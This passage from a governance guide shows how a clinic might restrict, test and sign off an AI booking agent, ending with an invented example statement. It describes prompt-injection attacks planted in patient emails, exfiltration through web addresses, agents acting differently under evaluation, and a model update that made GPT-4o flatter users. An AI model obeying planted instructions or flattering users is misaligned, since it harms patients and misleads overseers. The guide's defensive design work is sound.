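|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden task | It must not sort messages by urgency | The vendor's contract bans high-risk uses | None of its tools can set a priority |
| Excluded group | It must not reply to patients marked "phone only" | Somebody else may read the reply | A message from a marked test patient reaches reception and gets no reply |
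| Combination of capabilities | It must not have web access while it can read appointments | A planted instruction could send data out | A program compares the tool list with the approved one before each start |
| Missing defense | It must not handle appointments while the ownership check is off | The limit on disclosures depends on that check | Every ten minutes, a program requests another test patient's record and expects a refusal |
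| Missing staff | It must not run when no nurse is on duty | The clinic accepts the risk to patients with symptoms only if a nurse reads their messages | The nurses' sign-in record and the age of the oldest unread message |
| Stop condition | It must stop after 20 cancellations in an hour | A fault or an attack could empty the calendar | A counter in the booking system |

Some companies refuse to launch an agent until a particular defense exists. MSD, the drug company in IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels by how much they can do on their own. It will not enable the higher levels until it has software that enforces its policies on each action while the agent runs.

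Somebody also has to keep checking that each defense is still in place. Suppose the vendor tests a new version of the agent on a copy of the booking system, but a wrong setting connects it to the real one. The agent could then cancel real appointments while the testers assume it can't reach them. An automatic check before each test could catch the mistake. Similarly, the clinic's regular request for a forbidden record tests whether the ownership check still works. A note that the manager looked at the settings in March would not reveal a later failure.

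IMDA advises denying an agent's actions by default when its human supervisors are unreachable. To detect this, the clinic needs to check both the sign-in record and how long messages about symptoms have waited, because a nurse can sign in at eight and spend the morning with patients. If one of these messages has waited more than an hour, nobody is reading them, even if a nurse is signed in.

### Choosing a stop condition

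A stop condition needs a number, and the clinic can calculate roughly how often a given number would stop the agent for no reason. Suppose patients normally cancel seven appointments an hour, over 300 opening hours a month. If they cancel independently of one another, the Poisson formula gives the chance of *k* or more cancellations in one hour:

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{7^i e^{-7}}{i!}$$

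For *k* = 15, the chance is about 0.57 percent, so the agent would stop needlessly 1.7 times a month. For *k* = 20, it is about 0.0044 percent, or once in six years. With the higher limit, a few more patients may lose their appointments before anyone looks, but a receptionist can phone 20 people in an afternoon.

On a snowy morning, many patients cancel for the same reason, so the agent may reach its hourly limit and stop just when reception is busiest. An attacker could also cancel ten appointments an hour all day without reaching that limit, so the clinic needs a daily limit too.

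Stopping the agent is also risky because urgent messages are then left unread. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend designing agents so that part of the system keeps working when another part fails. According to LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a vendor's summary, IMDA wants responses that range from a scheduled review to halting the agent. After 20 cancellations, the clinic could remove only the agent's cancellation tool and let it keep reporting symptoms to the nurse. If the agent has to stop completely, incoming messages should go to reception, and the automatic reply about emergencies must not go to patients marked "phone only".

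### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that are much more dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into finding private data and sending it out. If any one is missing, this theft fails, because the agent has nothing to steal, never sees the attacker's text, or has no way to send the data. People tend to overlook ways of sending data. If an agent can load an image from the web or offer the user a link to click, the web address can contain the stolen data.

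Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a rule for deployment. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

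- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three properties, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Property C is broader than Willison's version because it also covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting a file. Meta intends the rule to apply only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

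In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant searches the web (A) and has its user's private information (B). The designers therefore restrict C by having the assistant ask the user to confirm every reservation and payment, and by limiting which web addresses it can visit.

The clinic's agent has all three properties. It reads patients' emails, has access to their appointments, and changes bookings and sends replies. The clinic could try to remove any one of them:

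- To remove A, it would have to accept only text that no attacker could have written. Patients' emails don't qualify, because patients forward letters and newsletters. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's case studies, has employees vet outsiders' questions before its public-facing agent sees them, but at the clinic somebody would then have to read every email anyway.
- To remove B, it would have to cut off access to the calendar, and the agent could no longer book anything.
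- To remove C, a receptionist would have to approve every change and every reply. At 30 seconds each, 20,000 messages would take 167 hours a month, or about one full-time job.

The clinic could instead argue that it has another reliable means of validation. The booking system opens only the sender's record, the mail system sends replies only to the registered address, and a receptionist confirms follow-up cancellations. A planted instruction then can't make the agent send one patient's data to another or cancel a follow-up without the receptionist seeing it. It can still make the agent cancel a routine check-up without anyone's approval, so on a strict reading the agent breaks the rule. The clinic may decide that a lost check-up is minor enough to accept, but it should explain in the statement that it departs from the rule here, and why.

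This argument also depends on the agent having no other tools. Suppose the receptionists ask for an agent that can tell patients which bus to take, so the clinic adds web search. The agent now also reads untrusted text from web pages and can send data out through web requests, which the mail system doesn't control. Willison warns that MCP, a standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages people to combine tools from different sources in this way. The clinic must therefore review the whole set of tools whenever it adds one. It could still offer bus times through a separate session that holds no patient data.

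An agent that satisfies the Rule of Two can still do harm. Meta notes that the rule does not address the agent's own mistakes, such as when the gym agent jumped the waiting list without any attacker. Two properties can also be enough for an attack. Suppose an agent reads incoming email and posts notices on the clinic's website, but has no access to patient data. This agent complies with the rule unless the clinic counts the website as a sensitive system. An instruction planted in an email could still make it announce that the clinic has closed.

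Many agents already in use would probably fail the rule. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that agents in companies often combine all three of Willison's capabilities.

### How strict should the restrictions be?

The strictest official advice is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate published this guidance on May 1, 2026, with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

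The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. Small changes in wording can alter a test's result, tests reproduce only some of the conditions of real use, and an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. The agencies conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation nearly impossible. They also worry that one component's error can spread through connected systems, and that the logs may be too long and repetitive for people to find what went wrong. Until testing and standards mature, they want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is necessary, since removing it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

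By this standard, the clinic probably should not run its agent, because an HIV appointment is sensitive and a missed symptom is not a low risk.

Singapore's IMDA updated its framework the same month, and it is more permissive. Under it, an organization compares the risks of each use with the benefits, limits what the agent can do, and decides whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. IMDA reasons that the risk varies greatly with the data the agent can read, whether its actions are reversible, how complex the task is, and how freely the agent chooses its steps. It also considers constant human oversight of every agent impractical at scale. Because tests before launch can't anticipate everything, it recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring.

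In one of its case studies, Dayos, a company that automates office work, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Resolve them with the user, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
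| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new permissions | Nothing |

Dayos plans to reconsider the last group as safeguards improve. It reports saving $121,000 a year in license costs, but the case study includes no figures on how often the agent makes mistakes.

The two sides are closer in practice than their main advice suggests. The six agencies also recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organizations to go beyond low-risk tasks. IMDA suggests approval for final decisions in health care and for irreversible actions, which it says include sending a message. If the clinic followed that literally, a receptionist would have to approve every reply.

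The agencies and IMDA differ most on whether limits outside the model can make up for weak tests of the model. If the agencies are right about testing, an organization that accepts the residual risk may not know how much risk it is accepting. IMDA's best answer is to prefer access controls to prompt instructions, because access controls work however the model behaves. That answer is convincing for disclosures at the clinic, where the booking system can refuse to open another patient's record, but permission settings can't detect a symptom described in an email.

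Neither side offers data on whether organizations that follow its advice have fewer incidents. Their duties may influence their advice, because security agencies have to deal with breaches, while IMDA is also responsible for developing Singapore's digital industry.

A clinic that applies the strict rule can also overlook what happens without an agent. If patients' emails now wait all weekend for a receptionist, a message about chest pain waits too. An agent that passed 99 percent of such messages to a nurse within minutes might be safer, even though the remaining 1 percent is a serious risk. Before deciding, the clinic should measure how long messages about symptoms wait in its current inbox. Where a mistake in the model's judgment could cause severe harm, it seems right to follow the agencies unless the agent clearly does better than the current process. For mistakes that a phone call can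 fix, the clinic can follow IMDA.

The clinic might begin a gradual rollout by having a receptionist approve every action. The agent could later make bookings alone, and later still cancel check-ups. Before each step, the clinic needs evidence that the agent is ready. A low rejection rate is not enough, since it may mean that the receptionist has stopped reading the drafts, as IMDA warns. To check, the clinic could slip 20 deliberately wrong drafts into 1,000 real ones and count how many she catches. It should also decide in advance which results would send the agent back a stage.

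A restriction is hardest to follow when everyone expects a launch. Suppose a clinic has told its patients that the agent will start on Monday, and in a test on Friday the agent opens another patient's record. Without a fixed criterion, the manager might persuade herself that one failure in hundreds of tests is acceptable. If the clinic writes "no launch if the agent exceeds its permissions in any test" before the tests start, she can cite that rule when the vendor pressures her to launch.

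### What makes a restriction hold

The clinic can impose the same restriction in several ways, with very different results. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent try to write to an address that isn't in the sender's record:

| Form of the restriction | What happens |
|---|---|
| A sentence in the statement | The message goes out, and somebody may notice later |
| A line in the agent's prompt | The model usually complies, but an attacker may get past it |
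| A clause in the vendor's contract | The message goes out, and the clinic may have a claim against the vendor |
| A permission in the mail system | The mail system refuses to send the message |
| A machine-readable policy | Enforcement software refuses, or asks a person first |

Contracts are still useful for matters the clinic can't control, such as notice of model changes. IMDA advises organizations to look for gaps in their contracts on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if they find any. A missing clause can therefore justify its own restriction, such as "The agent must not run under a contract that lets the vendor change the model without notice."

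Permissions can be specific. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates apply, and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside those limits. Terminal 3 sells data privacy technology, so the case study is partly an advertisement, but issuing a new credential each month is a good idea because it prevents permissions from staying in force after they are needed.

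The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can later exploit an approval that should no longer apply. Tuan and Sanyal's proposed gate, which would refuse to start a rejected agent, has a similar limit if nothing checks the agent again while it is running. The clinic's software, for example, has to detect when the nurse goes home.

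### Policy Cards

The clinic could write such conditions in a Policy Card, the format that Lobentanzer leaves enforceable rules to. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, designed it as a structured file that both people and software can read. The clinic would use it like this:

1. It records the scope, including what the agent does, whom it affects and which country's laws apply, and lists the relevant policies.
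2. It writes each rule as a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. The effect must be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation", which means asking a person.
3. It adds any exceptions. Each needs an approver, a reason and a time limit, so a manager can't switch a rule off indefinitely.
4. It defines what the software must log and how long the clinic keeps the logs. It also sets at least one threshold that counts as an automatic failure.
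5. A validator checks the file. It rejects a card with a missing section, for example, or one that expires before it takes effect.
6. Enforcement software reads the card while the agent runs and applies the rules to each action. Without this software, the card is only a well-organized document.

Three of the clinic's rules might be:

| Subject | Action | Resource | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
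| Booking agent | Cancel | Check-up | It belongs to the sender | Allow |
| Booking agent | Cancel | Follow-up | It belongs to the sender | Require escalation |
| Booking agent | Any | Any appointment | No nurse is on duty | Deny |

If a patient tries to cancel a check-up after the nurse has left, one rule allows the cancellation and another denies it. The main checks Mavračić lists do not compare rules with each other, so the clinic must make sure its enforcement software gives the "deny" rule priority.

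### Behavior certificates

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower document, called a behavior certificate, as part of a security framework for agents. The developer declares which tools, files and other resources the agent may use. The developer can distribute the certificate, or the clinic can inspect the agent and sign a certificate itself. The software loads the certificate with the agent and checks each tool call and resource request to enforce the declared limits. The clinic could use a certificate to let the agent read appointments but not write any files.

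The same framework includes "codified policies", which put rules such as "must not modify or send emails" into the text the model reads. These rules depend on how the model interprets them, so the clinic should put any important prohibition in the certificate instead. Neelou and colleagues warn that a misconfigured certificate can create a false sense of security. They report no test results and leave a detailed certificate format to later research.

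Neither document can express why a risk is acceptable. A Policy Card can link to a risk assessment, but the validator can't check whether the assessment is sound. Both also depend on facts that software can observe. A rule that requires a nurse on duty has to be written as "a nurse has signed in", so it still allows the agent to run if she is asleep. A rule about "messages that mention a symptom" needs a model to identify those messages, so writing the rule in a formal language does not make it more reliable.

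They also can't stop a person with the right password from editing the file. The statement therefore needs some restrictions on people, written in ordinary prose, such as "Any receptionist may switch the agent off without asking, and only the manager may switch it on again." The clinic should test this before launch, along with everything else on the list, and it isn't ready to start the agent if the receptionist needs ten minutes to find the switch. For OpenClaw, IMDA similarly advises attempting the forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work.

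## Who signs the statement and when it lapses

Once the clinic has tested its off switch, someone has to decide that the remaining risks are worth taking and sign the statement by name. The signature doesn't make the agent safer, but if a husband later learns of his wife's appointment, everyone can see who accepted that risk and what that person knew about it when signing. If "the management" had signed, several people could each claim they thought someone else had checked.

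For years, US federal agencies have required a named official to grant an "authorization to operate" before they switch on an information system. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) describes the procedure, which covers ordinary computer systems rather than agents. Organizations outside the government may use it voluntarily.

### The authorization to operate

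The signer is the "authorizing official", a senior manager who answers for the system. Her staff give her a package that contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports on whether the controls work, a schedule for fixing known weaknesses, and a summary. The procedure has five steps:

1. The system's owner and the senior privacy official assemble the package.
2. The authorizing official, or a representative, works out the risk with the senior security and privacy officials.
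3. For each risk, she decides whether to accept it or have somebody reduce it. After a fix, the assessors test again and add the new finding to their report without changing the original one.
4. She consults the official who oversees risk for the whole organization, then grants or denies the authorization.
5. The organization's other officials learn of her decision and of any significant risks.

The signer's staff can do most of the analysis, but only the signer can accept the risk, and she can't delegate that decision. At the clinic, the IT manager could draft every risk entry but couldn't sign for the clinic manager while she was on holiday.

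The rule about original findings is also worth copying, because a signer who sees only the clean result after a fix may not ask what went wrong.

The decision document records the decision, its conditions, an expiry date or a review schedule, and any events that should trigger a review. If the official finds the risk unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, she denies the authorization. The system can't start, or has to halt if it is already running. She can also withdraw an authorization later if the system's owner breaks its conditions. NIST's example is an organization that fails to keep up its monitoring. By that standard, the clinic's manager could withdraw her signature because nobody had read the alerts for a month, even if no patient had come to harm.

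For a system from an outside provider, the customer's official issues a shorter "authorization to use". She reads the provider's package and considers its age and how the provider's setting differs from her own. If the package is inadequate, she can ask for more information or controls, and her organization can add its own controls if the provider refuses. She then signs a statement accepting the risk.

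This suits a clinic that buys its agent, but the shorter form requires the provider to have completed a full authorization first, which few clinics can expect from a vendor. A vendor with 200 clinics could imitate another NIST arrangement, the "type authorization". In that arrangement, the developer's official signs for the common version of a system, and an official at each site accepts the risk of using it there. The vendor would test the shared software once, and each clinic would sign for its own permissions and staffing.

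### US rules for agencies' use of AI

Federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, health or access to services.

Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a human. The clinic could easily adopt this independent review by having a nurse who had no part in buying the agent read the draft. The manager would then sign a version with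 the nurse's objections attached.

An agency that doesn't meet these minimum practices must safely stop using the system. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must make this decision personally, confirm each waiver every year, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

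The deadline for compliance was April 3, 2026. FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the requirements. Others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some agencies had reclassified uses they had previously called high-impact. These changes may have been correct, but agencies make the first judgment about their own systems, so reclassification is also an easy way to avoid the duty to stop.

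M-25-21 still applied in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, explained how to apply it to hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) presents the guidance as a way to expand the use of AI. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, using AI to summarize a job application is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and bases the decision on that review, but it is high-impact if the official just ratifies the summary.

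The distinction is sensible, but both officials leave the same signature. Working time can help tell them apart. If an official needs ten minutes to read an application, 500 applications take 83 hours, so someone who approved them all in a day did not review them independently. The clinic can apply the same check to a manager who signs a 30-page statement four minutes after receiving it.

NIST wants a senior leader to sign, while OMB tells agencies in M-25-21 to let trained, accountable officials accept AI risks at the "lowest appropriate level". A senior person can refuse a launch and pay for repairs, but may never have watched the system work. A head receptionist knows which messages go astray, but may not feel able to overrule the doctor who employs him. For the clinic, the power to refuse matters more, because a receptionist can explain the problems to the doctors but can't give himself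 their authority. If several doctors sign together, each should record which risks she considered, because otherwise each may rely on the others to consider them.

### Whether the signer understands the document

A signature means little if the signer doesn't understand what she is accepting. A good safety case used to be evidence that somebody understood the system, because nobody could write one without that understanding. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is no longer true, because software can produce a coherent document in minutes.

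The proposed remedy is a second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, in which the signer claims to understand enough to make this particular decision. The claim covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and the consequences if it is wrong, and the reasons for considering this decision rather than an alternative. A gap in the last subject can undermine the whole claim. For example, the manager may understand the agent very well but never have asked whether an online booking form would do.

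For each subject, the signer has to show five capabilities. The tests in this table are invented for the clinic:

| Capability | What the signer can do | A test for the clinic's manager |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Explain why 500 refused requests support the claim about other patients' records |
| Explain | Put the argument in her own words | Tell a patient, without notes, what the agent could reveal about her |
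| Predict | Work out what a change would do to the argument | Describe what happens if the booking system adds a search by phone number |
| Challenge | Find plausible objections | Spot the error that a colleague planted in a machine-written summary |
| Revise | Say what would have to change to support the decision | Propose a new restriction after a test reveals a leak |

She doesn't have to understand everything herself, but where she relies on others, she has to know what their part contributes to the argument and why she can trust them. "The IT manager set it up" is a poor reason. "An outside tester tried to get around the check on our own system, and I watched" is a much better one.

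She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand, noting how much she grasps of each entry and whether her decision depends on it. The manager may have no idea how the developer trained the model, but the claim about other patients' records doesn't depend on that, so she can record the gap and move on. Her decision does depend on why some messages about symptoms reach the nurse late. If she doesn't understand that, she has to find out, rely on someone she has good reason to trust, or refuse to sign. If she feels uneasy without knowing why, she should record that too and look for the cause.

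Barrett and colleagues wrote tests of this kind for RobotCorp but did not try them on real signers, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. Encouragingly, members of the team found gaps in their own understanding while preparing the statements, even though they had built the safety argument themselves. The team also leaves open how far a signer can rely on other people's judgment. A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers, and it isn't clear how the chief executive could show that her trust is justified.

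A language model can write a Personal Understanding Statement as easily as the document it is about, so testing the signer matters more than the statement's text. Half an hour of unrehearsed questions from a skeptical nurse would probably reveal more than another ten pages. Questions about prediction seem especially useful, as Barrett's team also suspects, because a signer can't answer them by memorizing the statement.

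### Changes that void or reopen the statement

However well a signer understands the agent, they have accepted only the risks of one version, used by particular people. Some later changes should void the statement, so the agent, or the affected part of it, can't run until somebody signs again. Others should reopen the statement for review by a deadline while the agent keeps running.

| Change | How the clinic finds out | What follows |
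|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor's notice, and a nightly set of test messages | Void until the clinic has repeated the tests that depend on the model |
| Edited prompt | Software compares the prompt with the signed copy | Void until the tests have passed |
| New tool | Software compares the tool list with the approved one | Void for the whole agent, since tools can be dangerous in combination |
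| Wider permissions | The booking system's log of settings | Void for the affected actions |
| Different users | A decision to admit a new group, or a monthly sample of messages | Void for a new group, reopen for a gradual shift |
| Newly published attack | A named person reads security notices each week | Reopen, try the attack within two days, and stop the agent if it works |
| Incident | Complaints, alerts and reports from staff | Stop the affected function, then reopen |
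| New signer | The manager leaves | Reopen, and the successor signs or switches the agent off |

NIST has a similar but more general list for federal systems, and lets each organization decide which changes are significant, meaning likely to affect security or privacy. Significance is harder to judge for an agent than for ordinary software. For example, adding "try to resolve every request yourself" to make the prompt friendlier may lead the agent to pass fewer messages to the nurse. The clinic should therefore treat every change to the prompt as significant until the tests show otherwise.

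NIST advises organizations to reassess only the controls that a change affects and to reuse earlier results for the rest. A new model doesn't alter the booking system's ownership check, so the 500 refused requests still count as evidence, but the rate of missed symptoms has to be measured again.

A new signer also has to read the evidence and accept the risk herself. Under NIST's procedure, she may set new conditions for an existing authorization, but she can't extend its expiry date that way. At the clinic, this limit would stop a new manager from extending the old statement by a year just by signing it.

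### When the provider changes the model

The clinic can see most of the changes listed in the table on its own, but it may depend on the provider to learn that the model has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, without changing its name, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. A booking agent with a similar fault might agree with a patient that her chest pain was probably nothing.

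Smaller changes can also break an agent. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Software that expected plain code would fail on these marks, even though a person would ignore them.

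Sometimes the provider removes the old model altogether. In April 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove a preview of GPT-4.5 from its API. If the clinic's agent relied on such a model, the manager couldn't keep the old version for as long as she needed to test the new one. The statement should therefore expire no later than the model's retirement date.

These cases show why the clinic needs its own check as well as a promise of notice, though none of them shows how much harm a change did to the users of a deployed agent. Every night, the clinic could send the agent the same 200 invented messages on a test copy of the booking system and compare the results with those from the day of signing. If the agent handles 15 of them differently, somebody should phone the vendor before reception opens.

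### Fixed expiry or review after an event

A clinic that reviews its statement only when something happens avoids needless work, but it has to notice the event. Suppose the agent changes in an important way four times a year, and the clinic learns of each change with a probability of 80 percent. The chance that it misses at least one in a year is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

With review triggers alone, a missed change could go unexamined indefinitely. With a yearly expiry date alone, every change would wait for the renewal, on average six months if changes come at random times. With both, the clinic would examine most changes promptly, and none would wait longer than a year. (This assumes that the renewal includes new tests.)

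A fixed date also catches gradual changes that no single event reveals. The clinic's patients may get older, or the receptionist may slowly stop reading the cancellations she confirms. Renewal can become a routine in which the manager just changes the date and signs again. The clinic can make that harder by requiring a fresh sample of messages and a new round of attacks before each renewal.

NIST allows an organization to drop the expiry date under "ongoing authorization". The system must first pass a complete review, and continuous monitoring must then give the official enough information to keep judging the risk. NIST believes organizations can't manage this unless software does much of the monitoring. A clinic whose manager reads the logs by hand on Fridays would not qualify, so its statement needs an expiry date. One year seems a reasonable maximum, with a shorter period after the first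 launch, when the clinic knows least about how patients use the agent.

The software should also refuse to start the agent after the statement's expiry date. Otherwise, if the statement lapses on March 1, patients will keep using an agent whose risks nobody currently accepts. Stopping the agent would send 20,000 messages a month to reception, so the manager should get a warning two months before the expiry date.

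### Liability for what the statement claims

Patients, insurers and courts may hold the clinic to what it has signed. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and many states have similar laws. Under long-standing FTC policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the clinic advertises that its agent "never reveals your data to anyone else" without testing this, the claim could be unlawful even if no data has leaked.

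Two recent cases show how the FTC applies this to AI. In 2025, it alleged that Workado had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate, although independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general writing. The underlying model was trained mainly on academic texts. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it used results from English requests to claim 99 percent accuracy for all its patients. In 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and other venues, of overstating how well they detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv settled, and some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts.

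Neither case concerned an agent or a signed statement of its risks, but a reader could rely on such a statement as much as on an advertisement. The clinic should therefore check each sentence of the statement against the evidence before publishing it. ZwillGen, a law firm that carries out attack tests, similarly recommends in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) that test reports address whether the findings match a company's security claims.

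An accurate list of residual risks protects the clinic against the charge that it misled people. Each entry is also evidence that the clinic looked for problems and considered what to do about them, which would help if a court asked whether it had acted reasonably.

But the same entry proves that the clinic knew. Suppose a husband learns in June of his wife's appointment, and her lawyer finds the sentence "almost every such request from an individual account still succeeds" in the statement the manager signed in March. The clinic can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable. If it could have prevented the harm by having a receptionist phone patients with sensitive appointments, the lawyer will ask why it didn't. And if the wife never saw the statement, the clinic can't argue that she accepted the risk.

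This gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording, such as "some privacy risks may remain". Such wording would be bad for patients, and probably for the clinic too. Ignorance is a weak defense if an ordinary test would have revealed the problem, and internal emails may show that the staff knew anyway. The clinic protects itself better by recording, next to each serious risk, which further measures it considered and why it rejected them. If it can't give a reason it would be willing to read aloud to the patient, it should adopt the measure.

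An outdated statement offers the least protection. If the vendor replaces the model in June but the March statement stays on the clinic's website, the clinic is publishing claims about an agent it no longer uses. The person who voids the statement should take it down the same day and tell patients that the agent's risks are under review.

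## A complete statement for the clinic's booking agent

The clinic can now combine its entries into one document for the manager to sign. Everything in the document below is invented, including the people and the test results.

### The statement (invented example)

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Release 3.4 of the vendor's booking agent, with the prompt, permissions and tool list filed with this statement. We checked those ourselves. We have only the vendor's word for the model version. |
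| Purpose | The agent handles appointment requests that patients email to the clinic. It may look up, book, move and cancel the sender's own appointments, and reply to the sender. It reads names, contact details and appointments, not clinical notes. It passes any message that mentions a symptom to a nurse. |
| Exclusions | It gives no medical advice, does not sort messages by urgency, and does not handle prescriptions, bills or requests for another person. |
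| Users | Registered adult patients who write in English. Reception answers everyone else, and any patient may phone instead. The agent treats attachments and forwarded text as information. Patients who never write to it can also lose a slot because of it, and may complain to the manager. |

| Defense | Result on our own installation |
|---|---|
| The booking system opens only the sender's record | It refused all 500 attempts to open another |
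| The mail system replies only to the registered address | A month of logs shows no other recipient |
| The mail system blocks replies that name a department | It blocked all 50 test replies |
| Reception handles shared addresses and patients marked "phone only" | All 40 test messages reached reception, and the agent answered none |
| A receptionist confirms follow-up cancellations and requests to cancel everything | She caught 19 of 20 wrong ones |
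| The agent passes symptoms to a nurse | It passed on 594 of 600 old messages |
| The booking system limits cancellations | In a drill, it refused the 21st in an hour |
| A detector scans attachments (listed, not relied on) | It missed 23 of 200 known attacks. Nobody tried adaptive ones |

| Residual risk | Severity | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who can use a patient's mailbox learns when she has an appointment | Critical if she must hide that she sees a doctor, marginal for most others | Almost every attempt succeeds | High that it can happen, low about how often |
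| Another patient's appointment leaks by a route we did not test | Critical | Unlikely | Medium |
| A message about a symptom never reaches a nurse, and the agent's reply may reassure the patient | Catastrophic at worst | About 8 of 800 such messages a month | Medium |
| A patient loses a follow-up she needs | Critical | Rare, because the agent and the receptionist must both err | Low, after only 20 trials |
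| A planted instruction cancels the sender's own check-up | Marginal | A persistent attacker will probably succeed | Low about how often anyone will try |
| A routine booking is wrong or missing from the calendar | Negligible to marginal | 2 of 200 old requests, so perhaps up to 3 in 100 | Medium |

We accept routine booking errors without a further defense because a phone call usually fixes them. The model's judgment is the only defense against a missed symptom. Our own rules do not allow relying on it alone, but the doctors made an exception because receptionists had missed 15 of the same 600 messages and taken a median of five hours to pass on the rest. We have not tested messages from patients with learning difficulties.

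| The agent must stop, or not start, when | Who checks |
|---|---|
| No nurse has signed in, or a message about a symptom has waited more than an hour | Ana Brandt, head receptionist |
| The ten-minute test opens another test patient's record | Paul Hale, IT manager |
| Its prompt, tools or permissions differ from the filed ones | Paul Hale |
| It has made 20 cancellations in an hour or 130 in a day (it loses only the cancellation tool) | Ana Brandt |
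| The contract lets the vendor change the model without notice | Ruth Keller, clinic manager |

Any receptionist may switch the agent off. Only the manager may switch it on again.

Ruth Keller signed this statement on March 1, 2027. The practice's doctors accepted the critical and catastrophic risks on February 24, after hearing a patient representative. We attach the objections of a nurse who had no part in the purchase. This statement expires on August 31, 2027, or earlier if the supplier retires the model. A new model, prompt or tool voids it until we have repeated the tests. We also run 200 test messages a night to help us notice unannounced changes. If there is an incident, we stop the affected function.

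### Tracing each risk

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook for tracking risks, mitigations and their owners. Tracing each risk through to the evidence and the restriction is more useful for the clinic, because it makes a gap in any column easy to see.

| Risk | Defenses | Evidence | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused mailbox | No department in replies, reception handles marked patients | 50 blocked replies, 40 rerouted messages | No reply to shared or "phone only" addresses |
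| Leak by an untested route | Ownership check, fixed recipient | 500 refusals, a month of logs | Stop if the ten-minute test fails or the tools change |
| Missed symptom | The agent alerts a nurse | 594 of 600 | Stop without a nurse |
| Lost follow-up | A receptionist confirms | 19 of 20 | Cancellation limit |
| Planted instruction | Cancellation limit | One drill | Remove the cancellation tool |
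| Routine booking error | None, accepted | 198 of 200 correct | None |

The row for missed symptoms is the weakest. Its only defense is the model. The restriction doesn't help with the eight messages a month that the agent misses, because the nurse on duty sees only what the agent passes on.

If the clinic asked her to read a random 200 of the roughly 15,600 English messages that the agent handles alone each month, she would find one of the eight missed symptoms about once every ten months. Searching for words such as "pain", "dizzy" and "bleeding" would find more of them for the same effort, though it would still miss "a bit off since the new tablets". The clinic should add that search before it renews the statement, and preferably before it signs.

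### Four checks, with a defective line for each

| Check | Defective line | Repaired line |
|---|---|---|
| Every risk has a defense or an explicit acceptance | "Some routine bookings may be wrong." | "We accept routine booking errors without a further defense, because a phone call usually puts them right." |
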